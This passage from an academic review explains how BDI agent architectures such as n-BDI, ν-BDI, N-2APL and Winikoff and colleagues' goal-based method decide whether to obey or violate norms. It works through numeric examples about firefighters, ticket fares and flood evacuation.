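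2. **Relevance.** The firefighter multiplies the salience by its certainty that the rescue is risky (0.5) and its certainty that it is acting as a firefighter (1). The result is 0.32.
3. **Willingness.** It compares the consequences of obeying with those of disobeying, which gives 0.13.
4. **New desire.** Because 0.13 is above a threshold, set at 0.05 here, the firefighter forms a desire to abort. The strength of this desire is relevance times willingness, or 0.04. A plan for aborting is available, so the firefighter gives up its intention to continue and leaves.

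In step 3, the agent calculates the average desirability of the consequences of obeying, weighting each consequence by its probability. It does the same for disobeying and subtracts the second average from the first.

The firefighter believes it has a 50% chance of surviving if it aborts and a 25% chance of saving another victim if it continues. It values both outcomes at 1 and has no feelings about aborting in itself, so aborting and continuing each count as a certain consequence worth 0:

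- Obeying: (1 × 0 + 0.5 × 1) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.33
- Disobeying: (1 × 0 + 0.25 × 1) / (1 + 0.25) = 0.20

The norm's importance affects the strength of the new desire, but not the willingness. With the same beliefs about survival, the firefighter would pass the threshold even for a norm that the experts considered trivial.

A sanction is one more consequence of disobeying. Criado and colleagues assume for simplicity that sanctions always come, but they allow the agent to use a probability if it knows one. Suppose an agent values keeping its money at 0.2 and a fine at −1, and paying has no other consequences. Its willingness to pay then depends on how likely the fine is:

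| Chance of a fine | Average if it pays | Average if it doesn't pay | Willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| 50% | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 25% | −0.2 | −0.04 | −0.16 |

The agent pays if the fine is certain, but not if the chance of a fine is only 50%. A normality ordering can't represent this difference.

But averaging can make a violation look better when its consequences get worse. Suppose the agent is certain to get both the fine and an annoying letter, which it values at −0.2. The average for not paying rises from −0.4 to −0.33 because the letter is less bad than the fine, so the willingness to pay drops from 0.2 to 0.13. Expected utility avoids this by adding up the consequences without dividing by the sum of their probabilities.

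### Five firefighters in a simulated fire

Criado and colleagues tested their agent in a simulated building, a square grid with sides of 3 to 10 cells. Victims and one fire start in random positions, and a new fire breaks out at every step. A single firefighter carries victims to the door and dies if fire cuts off every path to it. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of grid size, door size and number of victims.

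The experiment compared five firefighters. One ignored the norm, and another always aborted when more than 31% of the surrounding cells were on fire. The other three were n-BDI agents that differed in how much they valued their own life and the victims' lives. The "empathetic" agent valued both at 1, the "coward" valued the victims' lives at 0.5, and the "brave" agent valued its own life at 0.5. The 31% limit and the n-BDI threshold of 0.08 were chosen because they gave the best results in earlier simulations.

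| Firefighter | Victims rescued | Firefighter survived | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the norm | 99.96% | 22.49% | 22.48% |
| Fixed risk limit | 80.95% | 79.16% | 63.14% |
| Empathetic n-BDI | 87.83% | 76.8% | 66.76% |
| Coward n-BDI | 84.22% | 79.8% | 66.17% |
| Brave n-BDI | 99.87% | 36.46% | 36.41% |

The first column gives the average share of the victims that a firefighter could rescue. The success score is based on the product of the two survival rates. By this score, the empathetic agent beat the fixed limit by 3.6 percentage points, a relative improvement of 5.73%. Criado and colleagues call this a small improvement and expect a larger one with several firefighters.

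The n-BDI agents also used more information than the agent with the fixed limit, which considered only nearby fires. They took into account how far away the door and the victims were and whether they were already carrying somebody. A fixed rule that used the same information might have done as well. The brave agent scored far below the agent with the fixed limit, so the benefit also depends on choosing suitable values. Because the norm had no sanction, the experiment did not test how the agent handles uncertain punishment.

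### Norms that nobody enforces

An agent that obeys norms only to avoid sanctions will break every norm that nobody enforces. Criado and colleagues raise this objection against López y López and colleagues, whose agents can follow strategies such as "fear" (obey every norm that has a sanction) and "greedy" (obey every norm that has a reward). Without information about enforcement, these agents have no reason to comply. The objection also applies to the agent that obeyed an authority only because it predicted a sanction. Better predictions make the problem worse, because the agent can more accurately identify which violations will go unpunished.

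The firefighter obeys an unenforced norm only because aborting has better expected consequences. If it thought it had a 90% chance of saving a victim, it would continue. The norm prompts the firefighter to reconsider but gives it no extra reason to stop.

One reply is that officials are not the only people who punish. Afshar Sedigh, Purvis and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of different belief facets on agents' decision*, include the disapproval of other people as a separate cost. They give the example of Alex, who is driving a critically ill person to hospital and reaches a red light. Even if there are no police or cameras, he may hesitate if his neighbours are waiting at the same light. Their formula has four parts, which for a violation are:

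value = gain − w × mental cost − (1 − w) × disapproval × chance that peers notice − official penalty × chance that officials notice

The mental cost is what the agent suffers for acting against its own beliefs, whether or not anybody sees. The weight w depends on personality. An agent that tends to question norms has a higher w, so its own beliefs matter more to it and its peers' opinions matter less.

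Suppose a merchant can gain 10 by cheating, with a mental cost of 12, a disapproval cost of 20, an official penalty of 60 and w = 0.5. If nobody can notice, cheating is worth 10 − 0.5 × 12 = 4, so he cheats. If his peers have an even chance of noticing, their disapproval adds an expected cost of 0.5 × 0.5 × 20 = 5. The value falls to −1, so he stays honest. Reputation can therefore support a norm that officials do not enforce, but only if somebody might find out. n-BDI agents can likewise treat a bad reputation as one more consequence with its own probability.

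The mental cost does not depend on being noticed, so if it were 24, cheating would be worth −2 even with nobody watching. Afshar Sedigh and colleagues simulated two historical trading societies, the Armenian merchants of New Julfa and the English East India Company, and concluded that agents' internal beliefs were pivotal in whether they followed the rules. In their model, these beliefs can also weaken a norm. For example, Alex may think that all rules must be followed, or that this one comes from the new mayor's nonsensical policies. Agents also change their behaviour if they think the institution is unfair.

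### Shame, fear and respect

Criado and colleagues add emotions to the calculation in their human-inspired model. The agent's willingness to obey is a weighted average of three values between −1 and 1: its own interest in what the norm requires, its interest in sanctions and rewards, and the emotions it expects to feel if it breaks the norm. These emotions are shame, and fear or hope about what will happen. Shame equals the norm's salience and can only favour obeying, while hope can favour breaking the norm.

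In their example, a software assistant plans a driver's route and speed. A norm requires drivers to slow down in heavy rain, but this driver wants to show off his new car in a crowded area:

| Factor | Reason | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | He strongly wants not to slow down | −0.9 |
| Sanctions | Fines are cheap in this area | 0.25 |
| Emotions | The norm has the highest salience, and he fears an accident | 1 |

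With equal weights, the average is 0.12, just above the threshold of 0.1, so the assistant plans to slow down. Without a fine, the average would be 0.03 and the assistant would ignore the norm, even though shame and fear are at their maximum. Emotions can replace the fine only if they have more weight. If they count twice as much as each of the other two factors, the average without a fine is 0.28, and the assistant slows down.

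Criado and colleagues' model calculates shame without considering the chance of getting caught, so shame gives an agent a reason to obey even unenforced norms. This is hard to reconcile with the theory the model draws on, from the social theorist Jon Elster. He argues that people obey norms to avoid the disapproval of others, who can only disapprove of violations they know about.

The formula for fear has a more serious problem for a model meant to handle uncertainty, because it ignores probability when the agent considers only one consequence. It multiplies each consequence's desirability by its probability and divides by the total probability, so with a single consequence the probability cancels out. The driver's assistant believes that not slowing down has a 25% chance of causing an accident, and calculates a fear of 0.25 / 0.25 = 1. It would calculate the same fear if the chance were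 one in a million or if the accident were certain.

Criado and colleagues compared agents that used each factor alone and in every combination, in 1,000 runs with randomly generated norms and goals. Agents that considered only emotions obeyed the most norms. In another 1,000 runs with the traffic norm, agents that considered only self-interest never chose to slow down. Those that considered only sanctions usually slowed down, except where fines were low, and those that considered only emotions almost always did. These results show that the formulas work as intended, but not that people decide this way, which the researchers planned to test later with human participants.

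An agent can also adopt a norm for its own sake. Boella and van der Torre mention a "respectful" agent, which always tries to fulfil the goals of the normative system. It includes these goals in its own ranking, so it obeys even if it predicts that nobody will punish it. Because it always puts the system's goals first, it won't violate a norm for any gain, whereas a large enough gain can outweigh shame or a mental penalty. This is the same fixed priority of obligations over desires as in BOID, so the agent also obeys harmful or pointless norms.

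Shame can have a similar effect. Criado and colleagues advise against using purely emotional agents where all norms are highly salient, because such agents obey almost every norm. The researchers also assume that whoever designs the normative system sets the salience of its norms. An organisation could then make these agents obey any rule by declaring it important, without enforcing it.

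## How are these decisions built into working agents?

Every agent programming language already has a way to choose an agent's next action, so a designer who wants an agent to weigh norms has to build the weighing into that choice. When an agent gets a new goal, Jason, a widely used BDI language, finds the plans whose trigger matches the goal and whose precondition, called the context condition, is true. By default, it takes the first of these in the order the programmer wrote them. In GOAL, another agent language, a program is a list of rules that the agent tries in a fixed order or at random. As Jensen points out, the programmer therefore either fixes the agent's preferences in advance or does not specify them at all.

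### Where a norm can enter the loop

The bluntest method changes the agent's plan library. Felipe Meneguzzi and Michael Luck did this in 2009 with an extended version of AgentSpeak(L), the language that Jason builds on. Their agent suppresses plans that would break a prohibition and adds plans for fulfilling obligations. Winikoff and colleagues object that such an agent cannot decide to break a norm. Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, in *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, add that its norms are too coarse, because each one can cover only a very specific instance of a plan or every instance.

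JaCaMo, a platform that connects Jason agents to a model of their organisation, sends an agent an event when the agent acquires an obligation, but the programmer has to write whatever reasoning follows.

Tufiş and Ganascia, in *Normative rational agents*, show in pseudocode how norms can enter the BDI loop at three points:

1. While updating its beliefs, the agent stores any norm that it receives from a trusted authority.
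2. Before generating options, it activates each stored norm whose starting condition is true and whose expiry condition is not.
3. While generating options, it checks each newly active norm against its other norms and its intentions. If they are compatible, it adds the norm to its desires. Otherwise, it compares the consequences, and breaks the norm if following it would turn out worse.

The check in step 3 does not cover desires. If Alice wants to stay at home but has not yet formed an intention to do so, her obligation to go to work passes the check and becomes a second desire, without any comparison of consequences. The agent then has to choose between the two in the next step of the loop, which filters desires into intentions, and the pseudocode leaves that step unchanged.

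Tufis and Ganascia built a version of this agent with Jade and Jadex, two Java tools for programming agents, and tested it on a scene from John McCarthy's short story "The Robot and the Baby". A household robot has a design rule against loving the baby, Travis, but its owner orders it to love him. Travis is hungry and will not eat without affection. The robot can either love, feed and heal him, or keep to its design rule and do none of these things. It breaks the rule because it believes that withholding love has worse consequences. The programmers wrote this belief into the robot, so the example shows how an agent can use a judgement about consequences but not how it could reach one.

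### Jensen's prototype

Jensen wrote a prototype of his decision procedure in Prolog, a language for logical rules. He chose it because it makes the rankings of worlds easy to program and because a GOAL agent can hold the code directly in its knowledge base. To apply a preference or expectation rule, the program searches the list of worlds twice, once for worlds that break the rule and once for unlocked worlds that satisfy it. Separate routines build Pref and Tol and combine them into a decision.

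Given the two rankings from Alice's case and that it is not snowing, the program returns a single influence, going to work. Jensen gets the same result by hand, so the program, like him, seems not to count an influence among its own expected consequences. He gives no running times.

A GOAL agent can already call this procedure, but the programmer has to understand how it works to write the code that calls it and acts on the result. Jensen would prefer to build it into GOAL as a third way of ordering rules, alongside the fixed and random orders. GOAL would then pick a rule that matches one of the chosen influences, and the programmer would only have to write down preferences and expectations. He left this for future research. He later worked on AORTA, a framework that adds reasoning about organisations to agents written in existing languages such as Jason.

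### Deadlines and priorities

An agent can also break a norm because it runs out of time. Natasha Alechina, Mehdi Dastani and Brian Logan designed N-2APL (2012), an extension of the agent language 2APL, for agents that can't both achieve all their goals and respect all their norms. The agent knows the priority of each goal and each sanction, and it looks for the best schedule it can keep. According to Winikoff and colleagues, the design assumes that each plan takes a fixed time that the agent knows in advance, and that doing one thing of a given priority matters more than doing any number of lower-priority things.

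Suppose an agent has an hour left. Finishing a report for a client takes the whole hour and has priority 3. The agent also has three obligations to colleagues, each of which takes 20 minutes and carries a sanction with priority 2 if broken. The agent finishes the report because it has the higher priority, and accepts the three sanctions. It would do the same if it could meet thirty shorter obligations in that hour, even if the thirty sanctions together would ruin it.

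In return, this assumption makes scheduling easy. If no two tasks have the same priority, an agent can go through them from most to least important, keeping each one that fits with those already kept. To check the fit, it can sort the tasks by deadline and add up their durations, which is why it needs to know how long each plan takes. If priorities could be added together, the agent might have to compare a huge number of combinations.

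N-2APL is less suited to norms that depend on circumstances. According to Meneguzzi and colleagues, it does not deal with conditional obligations or prohibitions, and its prohibitions can't have deadlines. The norm about train tickets is conditional, since it applies only to people using public transport.

N-Jason, which Jeehang Lee, Julian Padget and colleagues published in 2014, brings the same approach to Jason. The programmer annotates events and plans with deadlines and priorities. Extra steps in the reasoning cycle handle norms that have just come into force and schedule the agent's intentions around them.

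### Adding up violations in ν-BDI

In ν-BDI, violations add up. The name combines the Greek letter nu, which stands for norms, with a pun on "new". Meneguzzi and colleagues keep the usual BDI loop but give each applicable plan a score before the agent chooses:

utility = base utility + (norms fulfilled × fulfilment weight) − (norms violated × violation weight)

The base utility is what the agent gains by achieving its goal. The agent counts fulfilments and violations by simulating the plan on a copy of its beliefs, one action at a time, and updating its active norms after each action. It can do this because the programmer specifies the effects of every action, which most BDI languages do not require.

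In their example, a software assistant helps an emergency team during a flood. When the water in area 1 reaches a medium level, the plan is to isolate the area, evacuate everyone to another area, and deploy emergency workers from a third. Areas 2 to 5 are available, and the plan requires the number of the area that sends workers to be higher than that of the area that receives the evacuees. Two norms apply:

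- Nobody may evacuate people to an unsafe area. Isolating area 1 makes area 2 unsafe.
- Once people have left a high-risk area, the agent must deploy emergency workers there from nearby, which for area 1 means from area 2, 3 or 4.

With a base utility of 0 and both weights set to 1, the six ways to carry out the plan get these scores:

| Evacuate to | Deploy from | Evacuation norm | Deployment norm | Utility |
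|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 2 | Area 3 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| Area 2 | Area 4 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| Area 2 | Area 5 | Violated | Violated | −2 |
| Area 3 | Area 4 | Fulfilled | Fulfilled | 2 |
| Area 3 | Area 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |
| Area 4 | Area 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |

The agent evacuates people to area 3 and deploys workers from area 4. The simulation matters because area 2 is still safe when the agent starts to deliberate, and the ban on evacuating people there comes into force only after the plan's first action. Al's duty to tell Bob that he will not do his task has the same structure, so an agent of this kind could consider that duty before deciding.

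But the winning option, deploying from area 4, sends nobody, because the only emergency worker in the example, Lee, is in area 3. It still counts as fulfilling the norm because the norm requires deploying, whatever the result. The language also allows norms about results, and an obligation to get area 1 secured would have revealed a real conflict, because Lee can come only from area 3, and the plan then requires the agent to evacuate people to area 2, which is unsafe.

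Base utilities let the agent break norms when it has enough to gain. If evacuating to area 2 and deploying from area 3 had a base utility of 3, perhaps because it saved time, this plan would score 3, which is higher than the fully compliant option. A designer who wants strict obedience can set the base utilities and the fulfilment weight to 0 and discard every plan with a negative score. The agent then never knowingly breaks a norm, even if breaking one is the only way to achieve its goal.

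All violations have the same weight in this formula, so a minor breach of procedure counts as much as endangering evacuees. A designer could give each norm its own weight, but would then have to work out what those weights should be. The simulation also assumes that every action succeeds, so the agent can't account for the risk that a plan goes wrong and breaks a norm by accident.

According to Meneguzzi and colleagues, algorithmic analysis and tests on the emergency scenario show that the computational overhead of the extra reasoning stays within reasonable bounds. However, they report no measurements and leave a detailed analysis of the added complexity for future work.

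### A goal for every norm

N-2APL, N-Jason and ν-BDI all change the program that runs the agent, so a designer who already uses another language can't simply adopt them. Winikoff and colleagues instead express the choice in ordinary goals and plans. They want an agent to be able to add steps to a plan to comply with a norm, knowingly break a norm, and choose a different plan because of the burden a norm would impose.

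The main example is an agent that has to get to work. It can walk if it lives close enough, use a ride-sharing service, drive if it has a car, or take public transport, for which it needs a ticket. The designer adds the ticket norm in four steps.

First, the norm becomes a goal with three plans: buy a ticket, knowingly ride without one, or do nothing because the agent is not a paying passenger.

Second, the designer links this goal to the agent's existing plans at a point where the agent can still comply. If the agent can buy tickets online, the link can go anywhere in the public transport plan before boarding. If only the station sells them, the link has to come after the agent arrives there. In Jason, the agent can interrupt a plan just before a given action, deal with the norm, and then resume the plan. In other languages, the programmer can insert the norm's goal into the plan as an extra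 step.

Third, the designer attaches valuings to the plans. A valuing is a property of an option that counts for or against it, such as being fast, expensive or bad for one's reputation. The term comes from the psychologist Bertram Malle. Valuings can stay qualitative, and the agent doesn't have to combine them into a single utility. For the code, Winikoff and colleagues turn the costs into small numbers that indicate their relative size:

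| Plan | Valuings |
|---|---|
| Walk | Slow, sustainable, cost 0 |
| Ride-share | Fast, cost 3 |
| Drive | Fast, cost 2 |
| Public transport | Medium speed, sustainable |
| Buy a ticket | Cost 1, for the public good |
| Ride without a ticket | Perceived fine of 1.5, loss of reputation |

The agent adds the valuings of the last two plans to those of public transport, so it considers the price of a ticket or a fine before deciding how to travel.

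Fourth, the designer writes preferences between valuings, and the agent uses them whenever it has to pick a plan. An option is best if the agent prefers no other applicable option for the same goal. In symbols, where val(p) is the valuing of plan p and pref(v, w) means that the agent prefers v to w:

best(p) = there is no p′ for the same goal such that pref(val(p′), val(p))

In Jason, this test takes one rule, which the programmer adds to the context condition of each plan. Jason then selects plans as usual.

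The preferences must not form a cycle, so a finite list of options always contains a best one. Jensen's definitions do not guarantee this. The designer does not have to rank every pair, so several options can be best, and Jason then defaults to the plan listed first. In the published code, the plan for violating the norm comes before the plan for buying a ticket, so an agent rides without a ticket if it is indifferent between the two or if its designer forgot to compare them.

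### Buying a ticket, riding without one, or driving

The agent in the example prefers faster options, and among equally fast ones it prefers the cheapest. Its values affect how it compares both speed and price. If it values sustainability, it treats sustainable options as one step faster, so public transport counts as being as fast as driving. It also multiplies the ticket price by a public-spirit factor, which is below 1 if it likes to spend money on public services and 1 or more if it does not.

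In the three main cases, the agent values sustainability and lives too far away to walk. Winikoff and colleagues do not print the reduced cost of driving in the third case, so the table uses 0.5 as an example:

| Agent | Factor | Ticket | Perceived fine | Driving | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-spirited, no car | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Not possible | Buys a ticket |
| Not public-spirited, no car | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | Not possible | Rides without a ticket |
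| Neutral, cheap car | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Drives |

The first agent adds a step to its plan, and the second breaks the norm knowing what it may cost. The third would have taken public transport if it had not known about the norm, because the journey would have seemed free. With these numbers, an agent without a car stops buying tickets once its factor reaches 1.5.

The public-spirit factor changes how expensive a ticket feels, but it gives the agent no separate reason to obey. If the perceived fine dropped to 0.4, even the public-spirited agent would ride without a ticket, because the ticket would still cost it 0.5. Loss of reputation could be another reason to obey, and it is among the valuings of the plan for riding without a ticket, but it has no effect because both preferences consider only speed and cost.

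The perceived fine combines the size of the real fine with the chance of getting caught. Winikoff and colleagues deliberately do not specify how to combine them, because people rarely multiply probabilities by outcomes. The agent has no procedure for updating the perceived fine, so if inspections become more frequent, the designer has to change it. The n-BDI agent has a separate probability for a sanction, which would at least show which part of the estimate had changed.

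The example also contains a fixed priority, because speed comes before cost. An agent that does not value sustainability takes a car or a ride-share whatever it costs, and never has to decide about a ticket. An agent that lives near its workplace would accept any ticket price or fine to avoid walking, because public transport is faster. Winikoff and colleagues suggest that such agents could explain their decisions, for example by saying that they walked to avoid a fine, but with the preferences in their example, an agent would never walk for that reason. A designer could fix this by letting a large difference in cost outweigh a small one in speed, since the method allows any preferences that contain no cycles.

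### Changing the rules

Giving each norm its own goal lets the designer change the rules without rewriting the rest of the agent. For example, to let young children travel free, the designer only has to change the definition of a paying passenger.

A norm for concession tickets takes more work, because a passenger with a discount must also carry a card that proves it. A passenger can now break the norm by travelling without a ticket or by buying the cheaper ticket and leaving the card at home, so the new goal has four plans. Inspectors may be more lenient about a missing card, so the designer can give that plan a lower perceived fine. The existing code needs only two changes, one to the link and one to the definition of a passenger.

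The method can also handle plans that fail. In another variant, the agent may work from home at most three days a week. After using up its three days, it sets out for the office, but the journey fails and it is now running late for a meeting. It prefers being on time to following the norm, so it joins from home.

Prohibitions are harder to implement. If a norm forbids an action, such as making phone calls on the train, the designer replaces each phone call in the agent's plans with a goal for the norm. The agent then either makes the call in knowing violation of the norm, refrains from it, or makes it because the norm does not apply. But if a norm forbids a condition, such as being on a train without a ticket, the agent has to foresee which of its actions would bring that condition about, and ordinary BDI languages can't do this. Winikoff and colleagues suggest instead forbidding the action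 that leads to the condition, here boarding without a ticket. They acknowledge that the two prohibitions are not equivalent. For example, an agent that boards with a valid ticket and then throws it away violates only the original prohibition.

### How the systems compare

Winikoff and colleagues compare their method with earlier ones in a table of their own, which includes these systems:

| System | Adds steps to comply | Can violate a norm | Considers norms when choosing plans | Works with unmodified BDI languages |
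|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-2APL | No | Yes | No | No |
| N-Jason | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| ν-BDI | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| JaCaMo | No | Yes | No | No |
| Winikoff and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The four columns are the features that their method aims for, so it is unsurprising that the method gets a "yes" in all of them. Some entries also depend on how one reads the headings. JaCaMo gets a "yes" for violating norms, although Winikoff and colleagues write that it gives agents no mechanism for reasoning about norms. Meneguzzi and Luck's 2009 system, also in the original table, gets a "no" for adding steps, although it adds goals for fulfilling obligations.

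Other systems would do better in a comparison based on other criteria. N-2APL and N-Jason can plan around deadlines, which the goal-based method does not address. ν-BDI simulates a plan's effects, so it can check whether the plan would lead to a forbidden condition. This requires a description of what every action does, and Winikoff and colleagues doubt that the benefits would justify the extra work for programmers.

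The implementation covers only the journey to work and its variants. The slowdown from the additional reasoning has not been measured, and a larger system is planned partly to measure it. The designer still has to find the right places for the links and write the valuings by hand. The agent can't take on a new norm while it is running, because this would require adding plans at run time. If an agent were to join an organisation with unfamiliar rules, its programmer would need to add them first.
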